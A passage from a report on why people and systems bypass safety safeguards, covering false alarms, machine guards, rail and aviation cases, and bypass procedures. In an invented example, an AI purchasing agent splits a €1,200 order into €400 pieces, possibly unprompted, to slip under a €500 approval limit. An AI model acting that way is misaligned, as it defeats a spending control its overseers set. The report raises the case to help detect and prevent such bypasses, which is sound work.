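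The second experiment, with 48 other drivers, added clips without a hazard, which made false alarms possible. For one group 80% of the beeps were true alarms, and for the other 50% were. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately than without beeps. This supports the claim that false alarms do more damage than misses, but contradicts the idea that people adjust their response to an alarm's reliability, because the group with 80% true alarms did no better than the group with 50%.

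Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alarms may matter as well as the proportion. Their drivers had at least 20 in a session, whereas three of the simulator studies with more favourable results had eight or fewer. The drivers in the second experiment only had to look for hazards and were already about 93% accurate, so a beep could not help them much. A tired driver might benefit more.

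People also judge a false alarm by whether they can see a reason for it. A driver warned about a pedestrian who then stays on the kerb may find the warning unnecessary but sensible, whereas a driver warned about an empty road concludes that the system doesn't work. False alarms that people can explain reduce compliance less than those they can't, which may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Designers can test for this by showing operators a sample of false alarms and asking whether they can tell what caused each one.

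Telling people about the errors in advance has a smaller effect. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people search sonar images for mines with an automated aid. The aid raised false alarms on either 12% or 24% of the images without a mine, and was 83% accurate overall in both cases. The researchers told half the participants which rate to expect.

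The informed participants trusted the aid more but found mines no more accurately. When the aid raised more false alarms, uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. They seem to have copied the aid's bias, which disclosure prevented. However, even at the higher false-alarm rate, 45 of the aid's 57 alarms (79%) were true. The experiment can't show whether disclosure would preserve trust in an alarm that is false 99 times in 100, and telling people that rate might well destroy their trust.

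### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital prescribing software can warn doctors when a prescription conflicts with a patient's allergies, other medicines or kidney function, and doctors can usually override the warning with a click. A hospital can easily count these overrides, but the count doesn't show how many were mistakes.

In an invented example, doctors override 80% of allergy alerts and 80% of kidney alerts. They have a good reason for 90% of the allergy overrides, such as the patient having taken the medicine before without harm, but for only 10% of the kidney overrides. Out of 1,000 alerts of each kind, they wrongly dismiss 80 allergy alerts and 720 kidney alerts.

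A high override rate therefore doesn't show that an alert is useless. A hospital that switched off its most frequently overridden alerts would have removed one nuisance and one badly needed warning. Somebody has to review a sample of the overrides to tell such alerts apart.

The hospital could also sort its alerts by severity and stop interrupting doctors for the least serious ones. If false alarms affect doctors as they affected the students in the experiments, doctors should then take the remaining alerts more seriously.

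To check whether doctors still respond to alerts after a change, a hospital can compare how often they accept the same alerts before and after it. It should leave out any alert that doctors can no longer override, because the acceptance rate for those will be 100% whether or not doctors trust them. Acceptance is also only a proxy for what matters, which is whether fewer patients come to harm.

### What the designer can change

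The threshold is the easiest thing to adjust. Designers often set it very low to miss as few hazards as possible, and Wiczorek and Meyer identify this fail-safe approach as the reason for most false alarms in safety-related work. A better method is to estimate the detection rate and positive predictive value (PPV) at several thresholds, measure how often and how quickly operators respond at each, and choose the threshold with the highest product of detection rate and timely response rate. Response rates have to be observed because operators can't reliably predict what they will do after a hundred false alarms.

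Two sensitive detectors can achieve both better detection and a higher PPV than one strict detector. Suppose the alarm sounds only when both are triggered, and their errors are independent. Together they catch 98 of the 100 hazards and raise about 100 false alarms, so the PPV is about 50%. But if 10% of each detector's false alarms come from a condition that also triggers the other, such as steam on both lenses, there will be about 1,090 false alarms and the PPV will fall to about 8%. The detectors should therefore measure different things, such as temperature and pressure. Requiring both to trigger also means that one failed detector keeps the alarm from sounding. Using three detectors and sounding the alarm when any two are triggered avoids this problem but costs more.

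Graded alarms reserve the loud signal for the cases that are most likely to be real. In one driving simulator study that Song and Wolfe cite, drivers trusted graded warnings more than all-or-nothing ones and reacted inappropriately to fewer unnecessary warnings. But the lower grade has its own base-rate problem. If the strict threshold triggers a siren and the sensitive threshold a yellow light, the cases that trigger only the yellow light will include nine hazards and about 9,900 false alarms. Nobody will investigate all of those, so the lower grade is worth having only if responding takes little effort, for example if the system automatically takes a second measurement.

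The display can also show how likely each alarm is to be true, so that operators can respond at once to probable hazards and check doubtful ones. The figure must account for how rare the hazard is. For the sensitive detector, the display should show "about one in 100 of these alarms is real", because "this detector is 99% accurate" is true but misleading. People may still not take such figures at face value. In a simulated warehouse described by Zhang and colleagues, participants used an aid that was right 75% of the time. Those told the correct figure underestimated the aid, while those told 90% judged it more accurately. Exaggerating the figure would be a bad remedy, because operators who found out would have good reason to distrust the next one.

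If no threshold gives an acceptable combination of detection and response, the safeguard should act by itself. As a compromise, Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that the system act automatically when its confidence is high and ask a person otherwise. This keeps the number of questions low, which also matters for the approval prompts of coding agents, covered in a later section.

When a safeguard acts automatically, false alarms disrupt the work instead of using up people's attention. Suppose a hospital's prescribing software blocks every attempt to combine two medicines that are usually dangerous together. The block works even if doctors have stopped reading alerts, but it also delays treatment for the occasional patient who needs both.

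If a plant shuts down 14 times a day for no reason, its operator will soon look for a way to disconnect the automatic shutdown. A block therefore needs a false-alarm rate low enough that people seldom need an exception, and a quick, recorded way to make one when it is justified.

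## Finding out why operators disable or bypass it

Needless shutdowns are only one reason people bypass a safeguard. A technician may wedge open a machine's guard because he can't adjust the machine with the guard shut, even if the machine has never stopped needlessly. A more accurate sensor would not help him, so anyone who wants to keep a safeguard in use has to find out why people bypass it before choosing a remedy.

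### Six reasons for a bypass

| Reason | Example | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard slows the work | Opening a guard door stops the machine and costs a minute each time | Bypasses increase when production is behind schedule |
| A necessary task is impossible with it on | A technician has to watch the tool turn while setting it, but it turns only with the door shut | Nearly everyone who does the task bypasses the guard, including careful people |
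| It has been wrong before | A trip stopped production ten times last year for no reason | Bypasses tend to follow spurious trips |
| The operator trusts the primary system more | An AI controller has run for a year without a fault | Operators call the safeguard unnecessary even though it rarely interrupts them |
| Managers tolerate or order the bypass | A supervisor walks past a bridged switch every day | The bypass lasts from one shift to the next, and nobody hides it |
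| Bypassing is easy | A spare key hangs beside the machine | Bypasses are rarer on similar machines where they take tools or a password |

Several of these reasons usually operate together. Ease is not a motive in itself, but it lets a weak motive lead to a bypass.

Comparing the rate of bypasses in each task helps to find the reason for them. Suppose a machine's log for one year records 30 bypasses in 2,000 production jobs and 20 in 100 set-ups. Operators bypassed the guard in 1.5% of the production jobs and 20% of the set-ups, so it makes sense to ask about set-up first, even though production had more bypasses in total.

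### Guards on machine tools

The best-known evidence comes from German metalworking. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 workplace-safety experts for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006) and used a second, more detailed questionnaire to examine about 200 machines. Ralf Apfeld's article *Machine safety* (KANBrief, 2012) gives the study's most quoted result, that people bypass around 37% of protective devices, permanently or at times.

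The 37% figure is expert judgement. The experts presumably knew many factories well, but nobody inspected a representative sample of machines and counted how many had been tampered with. The 200 machines can't be used to calculate a rate either, because the researchers studied them as cases of tampering.

It is also unclear what the 37% is a percentage of. A statement on the study from the German accident insurers' federation, now called DGUV, applies it to machines rather than protective devices, and the difference can be large. If a workshop has ten machines with four guards each, and someone has bypassed one guard on each of four machines, that is 40% of the machines but only 10% of the guards. The 37% also can't be used as b, the share of demands that arrive during a bypass, in the earlier formula for effective PFD, because a guard that someone defeats for ten minutes a year counts towards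 it as much as one that stays defeated all year.

The study found that many machines had no safe way to do set-up, adjustment or troubleshooting, so workers had to bypass a guard to do these jobs. Other machines had a safe way, but the guard blocked the view or slowed the work. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) reports that 19.7% of the tampering occurred during set-up and adjustment and 10.7% during programming and test runs. The researchers also found a surprising amount during automatic operation.

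The project's leader, Kai Lüken, said in the DGUV statement that most of the machines were recent, so their age did not explain the bypassing. He also said that most carried the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European requirements, but Haghighi and colleagues put that share at half. In some cases the supplier had explained how to bypass the guard and provided the tools.

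Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) commissioned a smaller study of computer-controlled metal-cutting machines. *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* reports that managers, supervisors and machine operators all regarded defeating the interlocks as normal. They did it for jobs such as setting up the machine and clearing away metal shavings. HSE warns that the findings may not apply to the whole industry.

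Defeating an interlock can take very little effort. *Dangers of bypassing safety devices*, an alert from the South Australian regulator SafeWork SA, describes a machine that trapped a worker and broke his ribs after someone overrode the door interlock with a home-made metal key. The motive can also come from the company. Apfeld writes in KANBrief that many of the companies studied tolerated bypassing and some encouraged it. SHP's *Safety guards were “deliberately defeated”, court hears* (2015) reports that a British court fined an engineering firm for deliberately compromising its guards "for production reasons".

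### The steam train at Wootton Bassett

On 7 March 2015, a steam locomotive pulling 13 coaches ran past a red signal near Wootton Bassett in Wiltshire, 44 seconds after another passenger train had gone through the junction ahead. Nobody was hurt. *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains how the crew had disabled the equipment that should have slowed the train. The primary system in this case was a human driver rather than an AI, and the safeguards were there to catch his mistakes.

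The locomotive had two systems that could brake the train automatically. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn before a signal or speed restriction that may require the driver to slow down, and brakes the train if he doesn't acknowledge the horn within 2.7 seconds. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes the train if it passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. Both systems applied the brakes through the same valve. A tap near the cab floor, called the AWS isolating cock, could stop that valve from responding to either system.

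The horn sounded for a temporary speed restriction. The driver took 4.1 seconds to acknowledge it, so the brakes came on. The rules required him to stop and call the signaller. Instead he signalled to the fireman, who crossed the cab and opened the cock, and the train kept going.

Activity in the cab had distracted the driver, and he missed the yellow signal that warned of a red one ahead. TPWS detected that the train was approaching the red signal too fast and issued a brake command, but the open cock prevented the brakes from applying. The driver was at most about 230 m from the red signal when he saw it and braked. The train stopped 550 m past the signal, across the junction. RAIB calculates that with TPWS working, the train would still have overrun by about 420 m but would have stopped clear of the line the other train had used.

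The crew's decision was reasonable from their point of view. A steam train takes a long time to get moving again, and stopping would probably have delayed other trains. The driver also had little reason to think the braking signalled danger, because crews on this locomotive often missed the horn. The horn was designed to produce 90 to 95 decibels, but noise in the cab of a similar locomotive reached 91. Industry guidance recommends at least 15 to 25 decibels above the background noise. The driver was also leaning out of the window because condensation and smoke blocked his view ahead.

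Neither man fully understood that opening the cock also disabled TPWS, and the equipment's lights and sounds carried on as normal. They had removed the protection against passing a red signal for as long as the cock stayed open, but thought they were only overriding one needless brake application.

Using the cock to override the brakes was almost certainly an accepted practice among some crews. RAIB found usable recordings from only three earlier days on the main line, and on two of them a crew had done so. Witnesses' estimates of how often it happened ranged from virtually every journey to two or three times in several years. The previous crew had done it twice the same day in a depot.

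The operating company had several chances to notice the bypasses. The cock was supposed to have a seal that would show if anyone had opened it, but the driver said that in his experience it never had one. The data recorder's channel for the cock had been out of order since at least April 2014. RAIB could still detect the bypasses from other channels, but the company didn't routinely analyse the recordings.

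More training on the rule would probably not have helped. The driver had answered questions about it correctly in his last test and had attended a safety briefing two days before the incident, but he didn't know what else the cock disconnected.

### The emergency brake in Tempe

The bypass in Tempe, Arizona, was a design decision that the person in the driver's seat had no part in. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test an automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car had left the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

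The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives two reasons why Uber disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake unit also had no way to decide which command took priority if both systems tried to brake. These were real technical problems, and a car with two systems competing for its brakes could be dangerous.

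Uber switched off Volvo's brake, which was a fallback safeguard, and in a separate decision weakened its own primary system by delaying emergency braking. When Uber's system detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the system still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually.

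That left the operator, and the system didn't alert her when the one-second delay began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB found that she looked down 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

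| Seconds before impact | What happened | What Volvo's simulation predicts its own system would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Uber's system first detected the woman, but classified her as a vehicle | |
| 2.5 | | Warn the driver |
| 1.4 | | Start emergency braking |
| 1.2 | Uber's system recognised the emergency and began its one-second delay | |
| 0.2 | The delay ended and the alert sounded | |
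| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel, with the car at 39 mph | |

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo made the car, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's track test had similar results. A standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

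When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Since engineers could solve the conflict between the two systems, Uber had had good reason to postpone tests on public roads until they did, rather than test without the safeguard. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though it now tested at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before.

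Interviewing the people at the controls would have explained the bypass at Wootton Bassett but not the one in Tempe, so an investigator also has to ask the designers which safeguards switch off when the AI takes over and whether anything replaces them.

### What car drivers switch off

Private drivers have no production target or supervisor, so their choices show more clearly how annoyance and ease affect the use of safeguards. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, checked the settings of nearly 2,400 vehicles brought in for service around Washington, D.C. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* reports that systems that keep drivers from drifting out of their lane were on in 87% of them, compared with 51% in an earlier survey. AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Study* adds that collision warning or automatic braking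 was on in 94%, compared with 93% eight years before.

Changes in the lane systems explain much of the increase. Drivers switch off beeps more often than lights or vibrations, according to Kelley Blue Book (2024), and more manufacturers now avoid beeps. The study's lead author, Aimee Cox, told Collision Repair Mag that the new designs are "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". She also credited growing acceptance of such systems in general.

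It is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from less annoyance and how much from the extra effort, as an earlier IIHS study of 184 Hondas shows. The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017) reports that only a third had the lane system on, while all but one had the collision warning on. But according to ITS International, drivers could turn off the lane warning with a button near the instrument panel, whereas on two of the three models the collision warning was several steps deep in a menu. The comparison would look much the same whether drivers disliked the lane warning more or just found its switch more easily.

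The 94% for collision warning and braking needs the same caution, because many recent cars don't let the driver disable these functions. For those cars, the figure reflects only the lack of an off switch. A driver who can't turn a warning off may still ignore it, which a survey of settings can't measure.

### Predicting a bypass from what it gains

A designer can look for the motive before anyone has bypassed anything. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, includes a method for this in its 2013 edition, based on a matrix from the German accident insurers' research institute. It treats bypassing as something people do because it brings them a benefit in a particular task:

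1. List every task people do on the machine, including set-up, cleaning and clearing jams, and the operating mode they need for each.
2. Ask whether each task is possible with the safeguard working.
3. For each task, note what people would gain by working without the safeguard, such as speed, a better view or fewer interruptions.
4. Change the design if a necessary task is impossible with the safeguard on. If the task is possible but a bypass would make it easier, look for a safeguard that gets in the way less.

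The method would have drawn a steam locomotive designer's attention to the task of continuing after a needless brake application, where opening the cock avoided a long delay. But a designer can't know how a company will treat delays or whether its supervisors will ignore bypassing. Designers can therefore use the matrix to identify a motive, but not to tell whether people will act on it.

Haghighi and colleagues adapted the method for machines already in use. They collected 72 possible incentives from earlier research and sorted them into five groups: ergonomics, productivity, the machine or its safeguards, behaviour, and the company's climate. For each task, a safety specialist marks every incentive as having no effect, a slight effect (+) or a significant one (++). The tool then rates the probability of bypassing:

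| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Low | There is no incentive to bypass the safeguard |
| Moderate | Incentives exist, but nobody bypasses the safeguard yet |
| Significant or high | People already bypass the safeguard |

Five safety specialists tried the tool at four companies in Quebec, on 18 machines and 37 activities. They found bypassed safeguards in 20 of the activities, most often during adjustment, machining and troubleshooting. The most frequent incentives concerned productivity. The specialists commented that the incentives could change enormously between activities on the same machine, which supports the decision to assess each task separately.

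The specialists chose machines and activities where they knew or suspected bypassing, so the 20 out of 37 can't be used to estimate how common it is. The test also can't show whether the tool predicts bypassing, because the tool's two highest ratings depend on bypasses that have already happened. The main measure of success was a questionnaire in which an average of 82% of the answers were favourable. The tool is best used as a thorough checklist for discussion with the people who do the work. Haghighi and colleagues warn that safety specialists who fill it in alone will give subjective answers, because they don't operate the machines.

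### A spending limit on a purchasing agent

The same method works for an AI safeguard. In an invented example, an AI agent orders spare parts for a factory, and a maintenance planner supervises it. The payment service, which the agent can't alter, blocks any order above €500 until a manager approves it. Approval takes up to four hours, and no manager is on duty at night.

| Task | Possible with the limit on? | What a bypass would gain | Incentive |
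|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder gloves for €100 | Yes | Nothing | None |
| Buy 40 bearings for €1,200 | Yes, after approval | A few hours, with no great urgency | + |
| Replace a €2,000 pump by day while production is stopped | Yes, after approval | Up to four hours of production | ++ |
| Replace the same pump at night | No | A whole night of production | ++ |

The night-time order is the most urgent problem because the planner can't do the job without a bypass. But before anyone had bypassed the safeguard, the problem would rate no higher than moderate on the scale that Haghighi and colleagues use. A designer should therefore deal first with tasks that the safeguard makes impossible, whatever their rating.

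The next step is to work out how each bypass would happen and what else it would disable. The planner might persuade the finance department to raise the limit to €5,000 so that the agent can buy the pump. If the agent can place 20 orders a day, the most it could waste in a day would rise from €10,000 to €100,000. As with the cock on the locomotive, a bypass meant for one occasion would remove protection from later ones too, until someone remembered to lower the limit.

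The planner can get the bearings without changing the limit by telling the agent to split the purchase into three orders of €400. The agent may also do this unprompted, because its task is to get the bearings and the payment service has refused a single order. The limit would remain unchanged in the settings but would not restrict the purchase.

The table covers only the practical benefits of a bypass, so someone also has to ask about trust and about what managers do. Suppose the manager has approved all 60 of the agent's requests so far. The planner may conclude that the limit is pointless, although 60 good orders don't rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of nearly one bad order in 20. The manager may also decide the limit is pointless and start approving requests without reading them, which is another way of bypassing it. A similar problem arises when people approve a coding agent's commands.

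After a month of use, the payment records can show which of these predictions were right. Several orders to one supplier on the same day, each just under €500, suggest splitting. Approvals within a few seconds suggest that the manager isn't reading the requests. An increase in the limit late at night suggests a broken pump. To learn whether the planner or the agent split an order, someone has to compare the planner's instructions with the agent's log. The answer affects the choice of remedy in the next section, because a night-time approver would help the planner but would not stop an agent that splits orders by itself.

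## Keeping the safeguard in use and controlling bypasses

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. The primary system is a human rather than an AI, but the designers faced a severe form of the problem described in the last section, because fighter pilots dislike losing control of their aircraft and can switch the system off.

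The hazard is serious enough to justify taking control from the pilot. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when an undamaged aircraft flies into the ground. Some of these pilots have become disoriented, and others have passed out in a tight turn. Earlier safeguards sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot can't respond to.

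### Why preventing the crash comes last

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the system's three design principles in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid the collision.

The FAA VAIL Project is writing open-source versions of the system for other aircraft. Its paper *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains what the ranking means in practice. If the system can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, it does nothing, because it might otherwise steer the aircraft into the ground. It also does nothing unless a collision is imminent, because pilots would turn off a system that kept interfering.

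Arithmetic supports this order. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the crashes of this kind in the historical record. If a more cautious version could prevent all of them when switched on, but annoyed pilots so much that they had it switched off during 5% of the dangerous moments, it would prevent only 95%.

The drawback of this ranking is that a pilot loses the protection when a sensor is faulty. The cockpit display therefore has to show when the system has disengaged, or the pilot may rely on protection that is no longer there.

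### Acting at the last moment

To find out how long the system could wait before acting, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Lyons and colleagues call the time between this limit and the last moment when a full-strength recovery would still clear the ground the *nuisance budget*. Koltai, Ho and colleagues give it as 1.5 seconds in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. The system acts only after an alert pilot would have pulled up.

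Earlier designs had measured the nuisance by height above the ground instead of time. This works badly because the height needed to recover depends on the dive angle. In a simplified example that ignores the time needed to roll level, an aircraft flies at 200 m/s and recovers with a 5-g pull-up. In a 45-degree dive, it loses about 300 m during the pull-up and another 210 m in the 1.5 seconds before it, so the system should act at about 510 m. In a 10-degree dive, it should act at about 70 m. A fixed trigger at 510 m would interrupt every low-level flight, and one at 70 m would be far too late in the steep dive.

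Pilots can override the system or turn it off completely. The designers also helped them stay in charge by adding two arrowheads, called chevrons, that appear on the head-up display and move towards each other as a collision approaches. The chevrons meet when the system takes over, so a pilot who sees them closing can pull up first.

### What test pilots trusted and what they doubted

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots from Edwards Air Force Base. Koltai and colleagues also describe 15 test pilots, almost certainly the same ones, so the two papers are best read as one study. The pilots were 14 men and one woman, aged 28 to 65, and their median experience with the system was two and a half years.

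The pilots cared most that the system did not interfere unnecessarily. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen for themselves. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. The chevrons helped the pilots anticipate the system's actions, and the manoeuvre was the one they had learned in training. Most respected the engineers, and for that reason some trusted the system before flying it. They were also more willing to believe a fellow pilot about a new technology than a manager or an engineer.

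Pilots distrusted the system partly for reasons unrelated to its performance. According to one rumour, it had failed to prevent a crash, but the aircraft involved didn't have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with it when they had flown with a different system. Several said it would benefit their colleagues but that they were too good to need it themselves. Pilots who believe this have a reason to switch it off, and improving the trigger won't change that.

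Pilots can also trust the system too much. Three of the 15 said that having it would change how they fly, and one reported feeling more comfortable flying lower. The chevrons may encourage this, because pilots can use them to judge how close to the ground they can fly. Most pilots who tested the system during development wanted the chevrons off by default, while most who tested it for operational use wanted them on. The system's promoters presented it as a combat improvement as well as a safety one because combat systems get funding more easily, and this may have added to the problem.

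Eleven pilots drew how their trust in the system had changed. Most at first trusted it less than its performance deserved and ended only slightly below that level, which is about what one would want from the operator of any safeguard. But these pilots had helped develop the system, so they had reason to like it, and interviews can't prove which feature caused their trust.

Ho, Sadler and colleagues later interviewed F-16 pilots in operational squadrons and reported the first year's results in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). These pilots also generally trusted the system, partly because they knew it had saved lives. They tended to blame its faults on hardware. The study again found that the chevrons might change how pilots fly.

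The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both figures are undated, so one may be newer. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

The saves show that Auto GCAS works when it is on. In one, a student pilot passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the system began the recovery before he came round. But the counts of saves don't include how often pilots switch the system off. It is therefore reasonable to infer from the interviews that the system's restraint keeps it in use, though nobody has confirmed this with cockpit records.

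### Understanding and intervention on the railway

Reliability may matter less to people who have worked with the same automation for years. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 British rail signallers who supervised Automatic Route Setting (ARS), a program that sets the points and signals for timetabled trains. ARS is a primary system rather than a safeguard, but the signallers could bypass it as operators bypass safeguards, by turning it off, blocking it on one stretch of track or setting a route before it did.

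The researchers made 24 observations of 90 minutes each, in four control centres, and noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. On average, signallers spent 9% of the time intervening, but individuals ranged from 1% to 19%. Differences in traffic hardly explained this range, because signallers at the same desk worked at the same time of day with nearly identical trains.

A questionnaire helped explain why some signallers intervened less than others. Those who rarely intervened were more likely to agree that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more. The two groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought it was, since all the signallers agreed that ARS does well in normal conditions.

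The groups were small, with eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. Balfe and colleagues compared their answers to 19 statements for each of three activities, making 57 comparisons. About three would pass the usual significance test by chance. Nine did, so there is probably a real pattern, but any single difference could be due to chance. The results also don't show whether understanding the automation leads signallers to leave it alone, or whether leaving it alone makes them feel that they understand it. The study didn't assess whether the interventions improved the service.

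The finding suggests an easy improvement to safeguards. After each activation, the display can show what the safeguard measured, its limit and what it did, for example "steam off: pressure 11.2 bar, limit 11.0". This information, which the crew at Wootton Bassett did not have, lets an operator check the reading against another gauge.

However, an operator who understands a safeguard well may watch the primary system less. The signallers who spent the most time on matters other than signalling were more likely to say that ARS is easy to understand and that they trust its decisions when they are unsure themselves.

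### A procedure for temporary bypasses

Even a well-designed safeguard needs repairs and tests, and some jobs can't be done while it is on. The process industry therefore allows bypasses under certain conditions. Its standard, IEC 61511, lets a plant keep running with an instrument bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that substitute measures reduce the risk enough. The standard also requires authorisation, a visible indication of the bypass, a log and a maximum duration.

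The table applies these conditions to the pressure trip on the steam-heated vessel and to the €500 limit on the purchasing agent from the last section. The details are invented.

| Question | Pressure trip | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who may approve the bypass? | A manager who is not responsible for that shift's output | An on-call manager, using a login that neither the planner nor the agent can reach |
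| For what task? | Replacing one named sensor | One order for a €2,000 pump from a named supplier |
| For how long? | Four hours | Until the order goes through, or one hour at most |
| What protects people or money meanwhile? | A technician watches an independent gauge and can shut off the steam; the AI controller only gives advice | The €500 limit still applies to every other order, and the manager checks the price with the supplier |
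| How do others know? | A lit sign on the control panel, and an entry in the shift handover | A notice on the planner's screen and a message to the finance department |
| What goes into the log? | Names, reason, start and end times, and any dangerous pressure rise in between | The same details, plus the planner's instructions and the agent's orders |
| How does it end? | An alarm sounds before the deadline, and the trip then comes back automatically | The payment service cancels the exception by itself |

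Whoever approves a bypass should not gain from it. A shift supervisor with a production target will find it hard to refuse one. An AI agent may ask for a bypass but should never be able to approve its own request.

A bypass removes less protection when it covers a narrower task. With an exception for one pump, the agent can waste at most €11,500 in a day (€2,000 on the pump plus 19 ordinary orders of €500). If the finance department instead raises the limit for every order to €5,000, the agent can waste up to €100,000. Before approving a bypass, the manager should also ask what else it would disable.

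While a safeguard is out of service, the best substitute protection for many AI systems is to restrict the primary system. Operators can return an AI controller to giving advice only, or let an agent read files but not change them. This reduces the hazard without requiring anyone to watch a gauge for hours. It also gives operators a reason to finish the repair quickly.

If the new pressure sensor reads too high, the trip will shut off the steam as soon as it is automatically restored. The technician should compare the reading with the independent gauge before the deadline. If nobody does, a shutdown is acceptable on a vessel that is safe when cold. It would not be acceptable on an aircraft, where the crew should have to confirm that a repaired safeguard works before the safeguard can move the controls again.

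Each hour of bypass has to count against a yearly allowance, such as the 88 hours calculated earlier for this trip, because a deadline on each bypass doesn't limit the total hours. Someone also has to check whether dangerous events cluster in bypass hours. An update to the AI model during a bypass should cancel the approval, because the manager judged the risk of the system before the update.

An exception without an end date changes the design, so the owner should repeat the risk calculation before allowing it. The log helps to find these cases. The procedure is working if the on-call manager approves a pump at night once a year, but weekly approvals mean that the limit doesn't suit the job.

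### Removing the motive or blocking the means

A company can discourage bypassing by giving people less reason to do it, or by making it harder with locks, passwords and hidden switches. Auto GCAS relies mainly on the first method. Pilots can still switch it off, but they have little reason to because it triggers late.

Locks work well against bypasses that come from habit or mild inconvenience. If a spare key hangs beside a machine and the job takes only a minute longer with the guard shut, removing the key may be enough to stop the bypass. A lock is also worthwhile when one careless act could kill several people, provided that people can still do every necessary task. IEC 61511 calls for key locks or passwords on bypass switches.

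The same lock backfires when people can't do the job without a bypass. Suppose a technician has to set up a machine 20 times a year with its guard open for 15 minutes each time, or five hours a year in total. The company then puts the bypass key in an office, and collecting it takes an hour. The technician starts collecting it in the morning and leaving the guard bypassed for the whole eight-hour shift, which raises the total to 160 hours a year. A set-up mode in which the tool turns slowly while the technician holds down a button would have removed the reason to bypass the guard.

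People may also switch to a cruder bypass. If they can't bypass one sensor through the control system, they may bridge its wires, which leaves no entry in the log. A programmer who can't get an exception from the filter on a coding agent may run the agent under a personal account with no filter. The company would then record fewer bypasses even though its protection had got worse.

A sensible order is to make each necessary task possible with the safeguard on, then provide a quick, recorded exception for rare cases, and only then make it harder to bypass the safeguard. After adding a lock, the company should look for signs that the work has moved elsewhere, such as damaged wiring or a sudden drop in use of the official account.

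Another disadvantage of locks is that a safeguard can itself become the hazard, and the people nearby may then have only seconds to disconnect it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. In both, an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor showed that it was too high. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the nose was high. The crews had to deal with automation that took over because of a false reading, as they would with a faulty safeguard, although MCAS was not a fallback safeguard in this report's sense.

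The sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two, but MCAS used only one at a time. When the reading was too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail. The pilots could move it back with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after they stopped. Two cut-out switches disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, but the crew then had to move the stabiliser by hand with a wheel.

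On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew facing the same fault used those switches and flew on to Jakarta with the hand wheel. They were right to override MCAS, but according to Indonesia's accident investigators, their report to the maintenance staff did not mention the use of the switches or the stall warning that had continued throughout the flight. The aircraft took off again the next morning with the sensor still faulty. The new captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without using the cut-out switches, then handed over to the first officer, who lost control. All 189 people on board died.

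Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. It expected crews to recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and follow an existing procedure. The NTSB criticised this assumption in 2019, because Boeing had tested pilots' responses without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. In the real cockpit, the crew also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

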